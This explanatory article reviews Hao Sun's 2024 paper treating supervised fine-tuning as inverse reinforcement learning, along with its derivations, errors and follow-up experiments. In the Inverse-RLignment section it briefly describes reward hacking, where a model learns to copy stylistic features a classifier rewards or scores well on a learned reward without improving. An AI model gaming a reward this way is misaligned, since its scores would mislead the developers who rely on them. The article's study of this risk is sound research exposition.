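# Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Hao Sun's 2024 Paper

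## The 2024 paper and the ideas it builds on

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Further training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of this later training. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with one good answer, and adjust the model so that it gives those answers a higher probability, token by token. The answers come from a demonstrator, which may be a person or a stronger model. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) comes from research on agents such as robots and self-driving cars. It means inferring a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, usually to train a new agent on that reward.

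Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the two together. Hao Sun, of the University of Cambridge, is the paper's only author and posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 18 March 2024. He labelled it "Preliminary thoughts and notes", which is an accurate description. In the introduction he promises "rationales and empirical evidence" for making fuller use of SFT data, but the paper contains only a way of describing the problem and a set of derivations, with no experiments.

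Sun lists four take-aways. Learning from demonstrations can be more efficient than learning from comparisons between answers, especially when a strong general-purpose model is available to give feedback. Writing text one token at a time is a sequential decision problem, so earlier work in reinforcement learning is relevant to it. The SFT objective amounts to matching the demonstrator's whole answers under a measure called the forward KL divergence, which explains why a fine-tuned model tends to cover everything the demonstrator might write. Training with other measures may instead make the model concentrate on the demonstrator's most likely answers.

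None of the four is a claim that SFT infers a reward, although the title suggests one. Sun identifies SFT with behaviour cloning, a kind of imitation that involves no reward. In 2025, other authors proved the separate claim that fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward.

### Imitation with and without a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023), a forerunner of the 2024 paper, gives the example of a robot that should walk like a human. A reward formula for this is hard to find, but recordings of people walking are easy to supply.

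Imitation learning starts from such recordings. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning in which the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. When the trained policy acts on its own, one mistake can put it in a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it is more likely to err again. Sun quotes a 2011 theorem by Stéphane Ross and colleagues on how these mistakes can accumulate. If the policy errs at a rate ε on the demonstrator's states, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over T steps is C + T²ε, where C is a constant. If training uses the states that the policy itself reaches, together with the right action for each, the bound improves to C + Tε. For an answer of 100 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10 mistakes and Tε is 0.1.

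IRL is the branch of imitation learning that first learns a reward model from the recordings, then lets a policy act and trains it on that reward. Behaviour cloning falls outside IRL by this definition, but Sun's table of methods in the 2024 paper also lists it as an example of IRL.

Sun contrasts his proposal with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established method. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow users' questions, usually by SFT. Second, they collect preference data, meaning prompts with two or more answers and a label for the better one, and fit a reward model to it. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model based on the scores. SFT trains the model towards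 one specific answer, a token at a time, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid, because each comparison includes a worse answer.

In 2023, Sun classed RLHF as a form of IRL because developers first learn a reward from human judgements and then optimise the policy against it. He explained its advantage over SFT by arguing that imitation with a reward model and fresh samples works better than plain behaviour cloning. The 2024 paper applies this reasoning to demonstrations instead of human comparisons.

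### Text generation as a decision process

To apply this to a language model, Sun defines the states and actions. The state is the text so far, in a window that holds a fixed number of tokens. The action is the next token from the model's vocabulary, and the language model is the policy. His example begins with "The color of the sky" and two empty slots. The model adds "is", which makes the new state "The color of the sky is" with one slot left, and then adds "blue" to complete the text. (Sun gives the window length as six although the example has seven slots, an error he corrected in later papers.) Generation stops when the model produces a token that marks the end or fills the window, and the complete answer is one trajectory.

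SFT data has the same form. Sun takes the prompt "What is the color of the sky?" with its answer, "The color of the sky is blue", and splits them into state-action pairs. The first state is the prompt alone, and its action is "The". The second state is the prompt plus "The", and its action is "color", and so on to the end of the answer. Learning to predict the action in each pair is exactly behaviour cloning, and this equivalence is as well supported as anything else in the paper.

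Transitions in this token decision process are deterministic and known in advance, because the next state is always the old text with the chosen token attached. A robot's designers, by contrast, can't be certain what will happen when a wheel slips. But the token process doesn't come with a reward. People judge a finished answer as a whole, so Sun assigns zero reward to every step before the last, and there is usually no formula for the last step's reward. Where a program can check the result, as with many mathematics and coding problems, the check itself can serve as the reward. Lambert treats this as a separate kind of training alongside SFT and preference methods.

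Because the transitions are known, the paper claims that aligning a model from a fixed dataset is an online problem. (Alignment here means training a model to respond as its users intend.) This sounds odd because researchers normally call a problem offline when the learner has only a static record to work from, and here the annotators have finished judging. Sun counts a problem as online if the learner can try out actions and see which state follows, even if no one is available to judge them. A language model can always do this by generating more text. He therefore calls this online imitation learning, and the better of the two error bounds seems attainable.

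The better error bound also requires that the learner be able to ask the demonstrator for the right action in states the learner itself has reached, as Sun notes in a remark in the 2023 paper. This isn't possible with a fixed set of demonstrations. The model can generate new answers, but the data doesn't show how good they are. IRL uses a learned reward in place of the demonstrator's feedback, and the 2024 paper proposes a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrator's answers from the model's own. The model's ability to generate text makes these methods possible, but it doesn't guarantee the better bound.

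The premise also holds only within a single answer. In a conversation, or when a model calls outside tools, the next state depends on what the user or tool sends back, and the model cannot produce that by joining tokens.

### The case for demonstrations

Sun has several complaints about preference data. Often none exists for the task, so developers must hire annotators or query a general-purpose model to label pairs. The labels can be very noisy, and privacy concerns may prevent developers from showing the data to outsiders. Turning the labels into a reward also requires the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model whose assumption Sun thinks "may rarely be satisfied". He writes, without citing a source, that demonstrations are "always of much higher quality".

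Two months later, *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), by Sun and his Cambridge colleague Mihaela van der Schaar, explained the problems with preference data in more detail and added experiments. Labels are noisy partly because the same language model writes both answers in a pair, which leaves annotators uncertain which is better. Costs rise because preference learning works best when annotators keep judging new answers throughout training. The paper's examples of settings where demonstrations already exist are medical records that include the diagnosis or prescription and dialogues between customers and expert support staff.

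Preference labels are noisier when the two answers are closer in quality. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) worked through a simple case in which the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve and an annotator identifies the better answer more reliably when the gap is wider. The share of correct labels depends on the square of the annotator's skill multiplied by the variance in quality. Annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly when that product is 1 and about 84% when it is 10. A team can reduce the noise by choosing answers that differ more in quality, for instance by comparing answers to different prompts. This weakens the objection, since some of the noise comes from how teams collect preferences.

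Sun's first take-away is also hard to reconcile with the privacy argument. Demonstrations are supposed to be most efficient when a strong general-purpose model can give feedback, but a hospital that is not allowed to send its records to a commercial model for labelling would not be allowed to send them for feedback either. The privacy advantage therefore goes to organisations that already have good answers of their own.

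The history of SFT is another reason for caution. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT appeared, many papers offered a limited amount of SFT as a cheap approximation to RLHF, but later work repeatedly showed that developers cannot easily do without RLHF and related methods. This does not refute Sun, who does not propose to stop at SFT. It does mean that good demonstrations alone have been a poor substitute for RLHF, and that his case depends on what the additional objectives can get out of those demonstrations.

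### The Bradley-Terry model and Sun's change of view

The Bradley-Terry model turns the results of pairwise contests into scores. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, about 73% if the first response's reward is one point higher, and about 88% if it is two points higher. To train a reward model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Sun points out that direct preference optimization, a popular method without a separate reward model, rests on the same assumption.

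Sun's appendix introduces the Bradley-Terry model through chess. Each player's performance varies around a fixed level of ability, and the better performance wins. Sun gives this variation a Gaussian distribution, but that version of the model is usually credited to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published it in 1927. Sun and colleagues attribute it to him in their later paper. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two performances follows a logistic distribution. The mislabelling does little harm, because the training loss Sun then gives for language models is the logistic one.

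He then contrasts the use of the model in RLHF with chess ratings on three counts:

1. Prompts come from many domains, and some answers are much harder to judge than others. Sun compares this to one rating system for chess, Go and poker together.
2. Chess has far more games than players. In RLHF each prompt with its answer is a player, and there are about as many players as comparisons.
3. Chess ratings change after every game, so errors can wash out. A reward model that learns from a fixed dataset may lose that chance.

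Sun suggests that learning a second function to estimate how hard each answer is to judge might solve the first two problems. Standard practice is to set this quantity to 1 everywhere. The idea suits the first problem, but it seems doubtful for the second because it adds one more thing to estimate from the same few comparisons.

Eight months later Sun returned to the second problem with Yunyi Shen of MIT and Jean-Francois Ton of ByteDance Research, and reached a more favourable view of Bradley-Terry. They first contrast its use in ranking chatbots with its use in reward modelling. A public chatbot arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as answers. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons,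 so by that measure reward modelling should fail.

They explain that it can work because reward models compute a reward from an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a prompt and its answer, instead of estimating each score separately. Each comparison therefore also carries information about similar answers. Statisticians have known this variant since the 1970s as Bradley-Terry regression, which a sports analyst uses to rate a new team from its line-up before it has played. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way approaches the true reward, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows.

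The proof assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, that annotators' biases follow the logistic pattern, and that the reward varies smoothly enough across embeddings. It therefore does not refute the objection that people's preferences may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. It does show that sparse comparisons alone do not make the method unsound.

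The same paper also makes Bradley-Terry less important. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only needs to rank them correctly, and a plain classifier trained to separate winning answers from losing ones can do that. The January 2025 revision of *Inverse-RLignment* still contains the chess appendix, but Sun and van der Schaar now refer readers to the November paper for a fuller treatment and say only that the modelling assumptions "may not always hold true".

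Sun's position on collecting data had also changed by 2025. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a review of the field, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) grant that preference data is "more scalable and practical". Users can choose the better of two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, and asking them for ideal answers at scale would be prohibitively expensive. In March 2024 Sun had objected that preference data does not always exist, and the review raises the same objection to demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar still list noise, labelling cost and privacy as problems with preference labels, but they no longer list the Bradley-Terry assumption. They still recommend demonstrations as an often richer signal, particularly for personalised or open-ended tasks.

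## What the derivations show about fine-tuning

Sun derives all his training objectives in the same way. He picks a measure of how far the policy is from the demonstrator, drops the terms that training cannot change, and keeps the rest as the objective. The measure is usually a KL divergence, which averages the log ratio of two distributions' probabilities over samples from one of them. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution supplies the samples, and many of Sun's conclusions about SFT rely on this asymmetry.

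### Forward KL and the fine-tuning loss

Write d(y) for the probability that the demonstrator gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) for the policy's probability of the same answer. The forward KL averages over the demonstrator's answers:

KL(d‖π) = average over y from d of [log d(y) − log π(y)].

Training changes only π, so the first term is a constant, and minimising the divergence means making log π(y) as large as possible on average. A language model writes an answer one token at a time. The probability of the answer is therefore the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

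log π(y) = log π(a₀|s₀) + log π(a₁|s₁) + … + log π(a_K|s_K).

Matching whole answers under the forward KL is the same objective as predicting the demonstrator's next token. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36. The negative logarithm of 0.36 is 1.02, which is the sum of the tokens' negative logarithms (0.69, 0.22 and 0.11). The SFT loss is the average of this quantity over the demonstrations.

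The derivation is correct as long as the loss is a sum over tokens. If the training code divides each answer's loss by its length, short answers gain weight and the match is no longer exact. Sun also thinks the result "hints at" feeding the model tokens in sequence during training instead of at random, but that doesn't follow, because a sum is the same in any order.

No reward function appears in these steps, so SFT remains behaviour cloning. The later proof that SFT learns an implicit reward needs a different argument.

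### Matching every prefix of an answer

The SFT loss counts all the tokens of an answer equally. Sun also works out what happens if the policy has to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which is how often the demonstrator visits each state-action pair. In text generation, the state contains everything written so far and the action is the next token, so each pair corresponds to one prefix of an answer. Matching occupancy measures therefore means matching every prefix, and early tokens belong to more prefixes than late ones.

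For example, the answer "Deep blue" has three tokens, counting the end marker. Its prefixes are "Deep", "Deep blue", and "Deep blue" with the end marker. Adding up the log-probabilities of these prefixes counts "Deep" three times, "blue" twice and the end marker once, so the weights are 3, 2 and 1.

Sun prints a different factor, (K − k)/K for token k. He numbers the tokens from 0 to K, so K is 2 here and the weights are 1, 1/2 and 0. The factor should be (K + 1 − k)/(K + 1), which gives 1, 2/3 and 1/3. In a long answer the two factors are nearly equal except at the end. But the last token is the end marker, so a model trained with the printed factor would get no training on when to stop. Sun and van der Schaar repeat the error in the appendix of their 2024 follow-up, *Inverse-RLignment*.

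Sun suggests that the extra weight on early tokens may help avoid compounding errors, presumably because an early mistake changes every later state. This is only an intuition, and the follow-up leaves tests of these occupancy objectives to future work. The weights also make no difference to the best policy if the model is flexible enough to copy the demonstrator exactly.

### Reverse KL, and a sign the wrong way round

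The reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers:

KL(π‖d) = average over y from π of [log π(y) − log d(y)].

The model can generate these answers and compute π(y) for each, but d(y), the probability that the demonstrator would have written the same answer, is harder to obtain. Sun calls this term "always unknown", which is true for human demonstrators. If the demonstrator is another language model whose owner reveals its token probabilities, a developer can calculate d(y) from them.

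Where d(y) is unknown, a discriminator can estimate the ratio instead. Developers train it on equal numbers of answers from both sources to output D(y), the probability that answer y came from the demonstrator. A perfect discriminator outputs

D(y) = d(y) / (d(y) + π(y)).

Dividing D by 1 − D leaves d(y)/π(y), and so

log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)) = log d(y) − log π(y).

This score is the bracketed term in the reverse KL with its sign flipped. The policy reduces the divergence by increasing the score, so the score acts as a reward, and here the derivation does arrive at inverse reinforcement learning.

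In equations 17 and 19 of Sun's paper, however, the policy minimises the score. The error starts in equation 15, where Sun changes a minimum to a maximum without changing the sign of the expression being optimised. If the discriminator is 90% sure that an answer came from the demonstrator, the score is about 2.2; at 10% it is about −2.2. A policy trained with the printed equations would prefer the second answer and learn to write text that is easy to recognise as its own. The January 2025 revision of the May 2024 follow-up correctly uses a maximum in equation 10, but the token-level version in its appendix still uses a minimum.

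Even with the right sign, the score is only valid for the policy that the discriminator was trained against. Suppose the demonstrator gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the policy gives each of them a third of the time. The scores are 0.39, 0.39 and −2.81. A small step towards higher scores brings the policy closer to the demonstrator. But if the policy keeps training on these frozen scores, it may settle on one of the good answers, because the scores don't reward keeping both. A retrained discriminator would then give the neglected answer a very high score, which would move the policy back towards it. The method therefore alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy, which Sun and van der Schaar describe as unstable and computationally demanding. They later used a fixed reward model built from the fine-tuned model's own samples.

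Sun gives a further objective based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the midpoint between them and averages the two KL divergences. In practice the discriminator tries to raise

average over d of log D(y) + average over π of log(1 − D(y)),

while the policy tries to lower it. This is the objective of generative adversarial imitation learning, a well-known method from 2016. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the resulting reward, −log(1 − D), ranks answers in the same order as the reverse-KL score. That is enough for choosing the best of several answers. It can still change how a policy trains, because the spacing differs: when the reverse-KL score falls from 0 to −5, the Jensen-Shannon reward falls only from 0.69 to 0.01, so it hardly separates bad answers from very bad ones.

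### Covering and seeking, in numbers

Researchers often call the forward KL "mass-covering" and the reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a cluster of likely answers. The demonstrator with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 shows what they mean. Suppose a limited model can only choose between two policies. One spreads its probability evenly, while the other puts nearly everything on the first answer. The divergences, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are:

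| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The forward KL strongly favours the even policy because it heavily penalises the concentrated one for giving only 1% to an answer that the demonstrator uses 49% of the time. The reverse KL narrowly favours the concentrated policy, since it mainly penalises answers the demonstrator rarely writes, and the even policy gives the rare answer a third of the time. Sun groups the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the mode-seeking alternatives, but in this example it favours the even policy, as the forward KL does.

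A model that can assign any probabilities can reach the policy (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), which brings all three divergences to zero. The divergences lead to different policies only when something prevents exact copying, such as a model that is too small, too little data or incomplete optimisation.

An SFT dataset often has only one answer per prompt. On those prompts, the policy with the lowest forward-KL loss gives the recorded answer a probability of 1 instead of spreading probability over several answers. Any breadth the model has must come from pretraining and from similar prompts with different answers. So although "mass-covering" reasonably describes the objective, one can't predict from that label alone how varied a fine-tuned model's answers will be.

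### Which objective for which task

Sun recommends SFT for closed-ended tasks and adversarial methods for open-ended ones, especially where demonstrations are few. The advice for open-ended tasks makes more sense if the aim is one reliable answer and the model is too weak to learn the whole range of good ones. If such a model were trained to cover the whole range, it would also produce poor answers that lie between the good ones. But a mode-seeking method may drop most of the good answers to an open-ended request, such as one for a poem, so the argument is much weaker if the user wants variety. It is also much weaker if the model is strong enough to learn the whole range. Closed-ended tasks may have only one mode, in which case mode-covering and mode-seeking methods give the same result and SFT is preferable because it is simpler.

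The follow-up by Sun and van der Schaar offers some support. SFT matched the demonstrator on a harmlessness task, where acceptable responses are limited, and fell short on a more varied helpfulness task. But they used a different base model for each task, so the variety of the answers may not explain the difference.

More recent theory complicates these labels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied the usual set-up, in which a model is trained to maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They showed that the number of modes that survive depends less on the direction of the KL penalty than on its strength and the size of the rewards relative to the reference model's probabilities. When the penalty is weak, as is common, the optimal policy often has a single mode.

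Their KL term measures distance from a reference model, whereas Sun's measures distance from the demonstrator, so the result does not contradict his derivation. It applies once developers freeze the discriminator and use its score as an ordinary reward. With a reverse-KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the reference model spreads its answers evenly over three options, the demonstrator's probabilities are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and the reward is the score of a perfect discriminator between the demonstrator and the reference model. At β = 1, the formula gives the demonstrator's probabilities. At β = 0.1, the first two answers get about 60% and 40%, and at β = 0.01 they get about 98% and 2%. Lowering β therefore turns a trivial difference between two good answers into a near-total preference for one,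 without changing the direction of the KL.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that answers gain no advantage from being common. GX-Chen and colleagues also adjust the rewards, and report better quality and diversity with either forward or reverse KL.

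Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disagree with the view that the choice of divergence is secondary. They start from the finding that reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt while making it less likely that any of several attempts succeeds, and argue that researchers have overlooked alternatives to the reverse KL as a remedy. The two views are partly compatible, because a penalty's form can matter even where its strength matters more. Neither supports a rule that assigns SFT to closed-ended tasks and adversarial training to open-ended ones.

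### Do mistakes compound?

Sun's other reason for going beyond SFT is that a cloned policy's mistakes lead to further mistakes. The quadratic and linear bounds on these mistakes come from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which cites a sequence-prediction example where mistakes do grow quadratically. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the paper's formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with a worst-case bound of 10.

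Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which asks the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches and retrains the learner on all the data collected so far. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost. If the demonstrator could recover from a slip within a few steps, u is small and the bound is linear in T. If one slip ruins everything after it, as a wrong step in a long calculation could, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Sun and van der Schaar leave out u when they restate the bound in the appendix of their follow-up.

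A remedy may not be needed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the same equivalence Sun derived, that training on token log-probabilities fits the distribution of whole answers. The older analysis bounds the error per token and then lets it accumulate, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the error on the whole answer directly. For a demonstrator who always gives the same answer to a prompt, they consider the chance that the learner departs from that answer at any point. Error need not accumulate in this analysis, because that chance is the same whether the learner or the demonstrator writes the answer, since the preceding text is identical in both cases until the first departure.

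With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of policies the model could represent, and R the largest total reward for an answer. The length of the answer does not appear. If each token earns its own reward, R grows with length and the shortfall grows linearly. But Sun assumes a single reward at the end, and in that case R stays fixed. His own description of text generation is the one in which longer answers do least harm.

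Human and model demonstrators vary their answers, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n instead of n. If the only reward comes at the end, the shortfall still doesn't depend on length. With a reward at every token, the number of demonstrations required can grow with the square of the length, but Foster and colleagues prove that this holds for every algorithm, including those that can query the demonstrator. They also find contrived cases in which queries help for other reasons, and they note earlier work in which knowing how states change, without access to the demonstrator, improved the dependence on length. That earlier work is the closest theoretical support for Sun's use of generated text, though much of it concerns problems small enough to list every state in a table.

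The favourable result depends mainly on two conditions. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and it must be able to represent the demonstrator exactly. The second is a much stronger assumption. In simulated walking and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues varied the length from 50 to 500 steps and found no significant increase in the shortfall. They then trained a small transformer to close sequences of brackets in the right order and had an identical network imitate it. In this test, their only one on anything like language, the imitator got worse as the sequences grew. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, and the size of the network's weights grew accordingly.

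*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model cannot represent the demonstrator, as when a small model learns from a large one. Errors then compound again. The paper measures error as a squared distance between the model's and the demonstrator's distributions of whole answers, and compares the trained model with the best one its architecture allows. Even in well-behaved cases, ordinary next-token training can leave an error that is larger by a factor proportional to the answer's length. If the best available model had an error of 0.001, training on 100-token answers could leave an error on the order of 0.1.

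A modified loss keeps the factor close to the length, but no objective that sums a loss over tokens can do better in general. This limit also applies to the objectives of online methods such as DAgger. The demonstrations still contain enough information to avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with an estimator that has a min-max form, like Sun's adversarial objectives. Their estimator is different from his, though, and they consider it computationally impractical.

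## Sun and van der Schaar's experiments with demonstration data

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and the first experiments on Sun's ideas avoided it. In *Inverse-RLignment* (May 2024), Sun and van der Schaar train a classifier once and then keep it as a fixed reward model. Their approach, Alignment from Demonstrations (AfD), uses demonstration data alone. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, both small models even in 2024.

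The discriminator's purpose also changed. In the March paper, it helps the policy match the demonstrator, and it could not tell a perfect policy's answers from the demonstrator's. In the follow-up, the goal is the reward model itself, because a reward can in principle favour answers better than the demonstrator's. This focus on learning a reward makes the follow-up a clearer case of IRL than the March paper.

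### The algorithm

The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model on the demonstrations in the usual way.
2. For each training prompt, sample an answer from the original model and another from the fine-tuned model.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of answers apart, with the fine-tuned model's answers as the positive examples.
4. Use the classifier's raw score as a reward, either to train the model further by reinforcement learning or to choose among its answers.

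Most of the experiments use best-of-N sampling. The fine-tuned model generates N answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The language model needs no further training, so the result depends on the quality of the reward rather than on how well a reinforcement learning algorithm runs.

The demonstrations are used only in the first step. Although they are the best answers available, the classifier's positive examples come from the fine-tuned model and its negative examples from the original model. If GPT-4 wrote the positives and GPT-2 the negatives, a classifier could separate them by word choice or formatting without learning what makes an answer good. A model trained to maximise the classifier's score would then copy those features, which is called reward hacking. The original and fine-tuned models are the same network before and after training, so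 their answers have more of these features in common, and the remaining differences are more likely to matter. The classifier will also have to score the fine-tuned model's answers later, so it helps to train it on them.

This only partly solves the problem, because fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers teaches a small model some of GPT-4's style as well as its substance, and the classifier can still reward that style.

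### What the reward measures

As in the reverse-KL derivation, a perfect discriminator's score is the log ratio of its two sources' probabilities. Here the sources are the fine-tuned model, π_SFT, and the original model, π₀, so the reward is

r(y) = log π_SFT(y) − log π₀(y).

Developers have both models and can calculate both probabilities, so they don't strictly need a classifier. The formula is an implicit reward because it comes directly from the models' probabilities. Sun and van der Schaar construct this reward after fine-tuning by comparing the two models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning itself infers a reward.

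The reward depends on how much fine-tuning changed an answer's probability, not on how probable the answer is. An answer whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30 scores log 3, or 1.10. One whose probability rises from 0.40 to 0.45 scores only 0.12, although the fine-tuned model is more likely to write it than the first answer.

Suppose a third answer has the remaining probability, which falls from 0.50 to 0.25, for a score of −0.69. Best-of-N returns the first answer whenever it is among the samples, which happens 51% of the time with two samples and 97% with ten. If fine-tuning had copied the demonstrator exactly, both would give the second answer 45% of the time. Best-of-10 would return it less than 3% of the time, so selection would move the output away from the demonstrator's.

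Sun and van der Schaar intend this. They want to extrapolate, an idea they take from work on imitation learning by Brown and colleagues in 2019: if fine-tuning moved the model from worse answers towards better ones, going further in the same direction may improve it again. They show that maximising the average reward means maximising

KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π‖π_SFT),

which takes the policy away from the original model while keeping it near the fine-tuned one. The demonstrator's distribution appears nowhere in this expression. They still label these steps "AfD with Reverse-KL", but a higher reward no longer means a smaller divergence from the demonstrator.

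Whether extrapolation helps therefore depends on what fine-tuning changed. If it made the model more careful, the reward favours the most careful answers. If it also made the model blander or quicker to refuse, the reward favours those traits too, because the formula doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. The reward may also favour longer answers, because the log ratio is a sum over tokens, and each token in the fine-tuned model's own answers adds zero or more on average. The experiments capped answers at 48 tokens for one task and 128 for the other, which limited this bias.

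### Results on harmlessness and helpfulness

The prompts came from a dataset of conversations that Anthropic published in 2022, with human labels for the better of two replies. Its Harmless part tests how a model handles dangerous or offensive requests, and its Helpful part tests ordinary assistance. Sun and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 to complete the conversations and used its replies as demonstrations. They got demonstrations for 42,700 of the 43,800 training prompts in Helpful. Because of GPT-4's content filter, they got only 25,600 for the 42,500 in Harmless, so about 40% of those prompts have no demonstration, presumably including many of the worst requests.

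They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Harmless and Gemma on Helpful. For most of the scoring, they used publicly available reward models instead of human judges. They call these reward models "golden", but both were small. The one for Harmless was a larger GPT-2, and the one for Helpful was another two-billion-parameter Gemma.

They began with methods that need only one round of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) worked better on the demonstrations, with the original model's answers as the rejected ones, than on Anthropic's human preference data. SFT on the preferred replies in Anthropic's data barely improved the models, which suggests that answer quality is a confound. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, while older and weaker models wrote the replies in Anthropic's dataset, so the experiment tests the quality of the answers as much as the type of data.

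The main test compared five rewards for choosing among the fine-tuned GPT-2's answers on Harmless. The win rate is how often the chosen answer beat the one that the model gives without random sampling:

| Source of the reward | Score, N = 2 | Score, N = 10 | Score, N = 50 | Win rate, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form | 1.926 | 2.282 | 2.383 | 83.5% |
| Classifier, fine-tuned against original | 1.901 | 2.171 | 2.333 | 80.5% |
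| Human preferences | 1.856 | 2.020 | 2.058 | 73.5% |
| Classifier, demonstrations against original | 1.691 | 1.506 | 1.330 | 19.3% |
| Classifier, demonstrations against fine-tuned | 1.664 | 1.420 | 1.306 | 16.7% |

The two classifiers that used demonstrations as positive examples do worse as the number of answers they can choose from increases. One would expect this if their scores reflected something other than quality, and it is the paper's best evidence for leaving the demonstrations out.

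This result also raises doubt about the method in the March paper. If a developer started Sun's adversarial method from a fine-tuned model, the first discriminator would be the one in the bottom row. The result doesn't refute the full method, in which the developer retrains the discriminator as the policy changes, because retraining might correct the problem. Sun and van der Schaar left this repeated adversarial training to future work. Some of their runs already took more than 45 hours.

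The results of the closed form and the classifier that approximates it differ by less than their spread (±0.061 and ±0.122 at N = 50), so the classifier seems to have learned roughly the right ratio. The classifier also needs less memory, because it can be a small addition to a language model, whereas the closed form requires two or three whole models in memory.

The lead over human preferences is larger, at 0.275, but the comparison is uneven. The human preference reward was trained on people's judgements of other models' replies, then used to score answers from a GPT-2 fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4. The classifier was trained on that same GPT-2's answers. A fairer test would have had annotators compare pairs of the fine-tuned GPT-2's answers.

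### GPT-4 as the judge

Sun and van der Schaar also asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better. They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order of the answers, and counted a win only if GPT-4 chose the same answer both times. Best-of-N with their reward beat plain SFT in 67.7% of Harmless comparisons and lost in 17.6%. On Helpful, it won 93.2% and lost 2.9%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

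Best-of-N with the human preference reward beat plain SFT in 48.6% of Harmless comparisons and 94.3% of Helpful ones. In direct comparisons, the demonstration-based reward beat the human preference reward on Harmless, 42.2% to 22.7%, and lost to it on Helpful, 31.8% to 38.3%. Sun and van der Schaar describe the two as matching, which seems fair for the two tasks taken together, although the Helpful gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. The Helpful results also suggest that most of the 93.2% win rate comes from having many answers to choose from, since a very different reward did just as well.

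It is unclear how many answers Sun and van der Schaar generated per prompt. They estimate that the selected answers are about 10 nats from the fine-tuned model. The standard formula for best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives at most 5.9 nats for N = 1,000, the largest number they mention. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 answers per prompt. Even generating 1,000 takes far more computation than plain SFT, which generates one.

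GPT-4 was both demonstrator and judge, and the reward pushes answers further in the direction that imitating GPT-4 had taken them. If GPT-4 rates answers in its own style more highly, the result is inflated. Such a bias couldn't explain the whole result, because the human preference reward did equally well on Helpful and the separate reward models also scored the new method higher on Harmless. But no people rated the answers. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a model can score well on a learned reward without really improving, and they suggest combining their reward with one from human preferences as a safeguard.

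### Comparison with self-play fine-tuning

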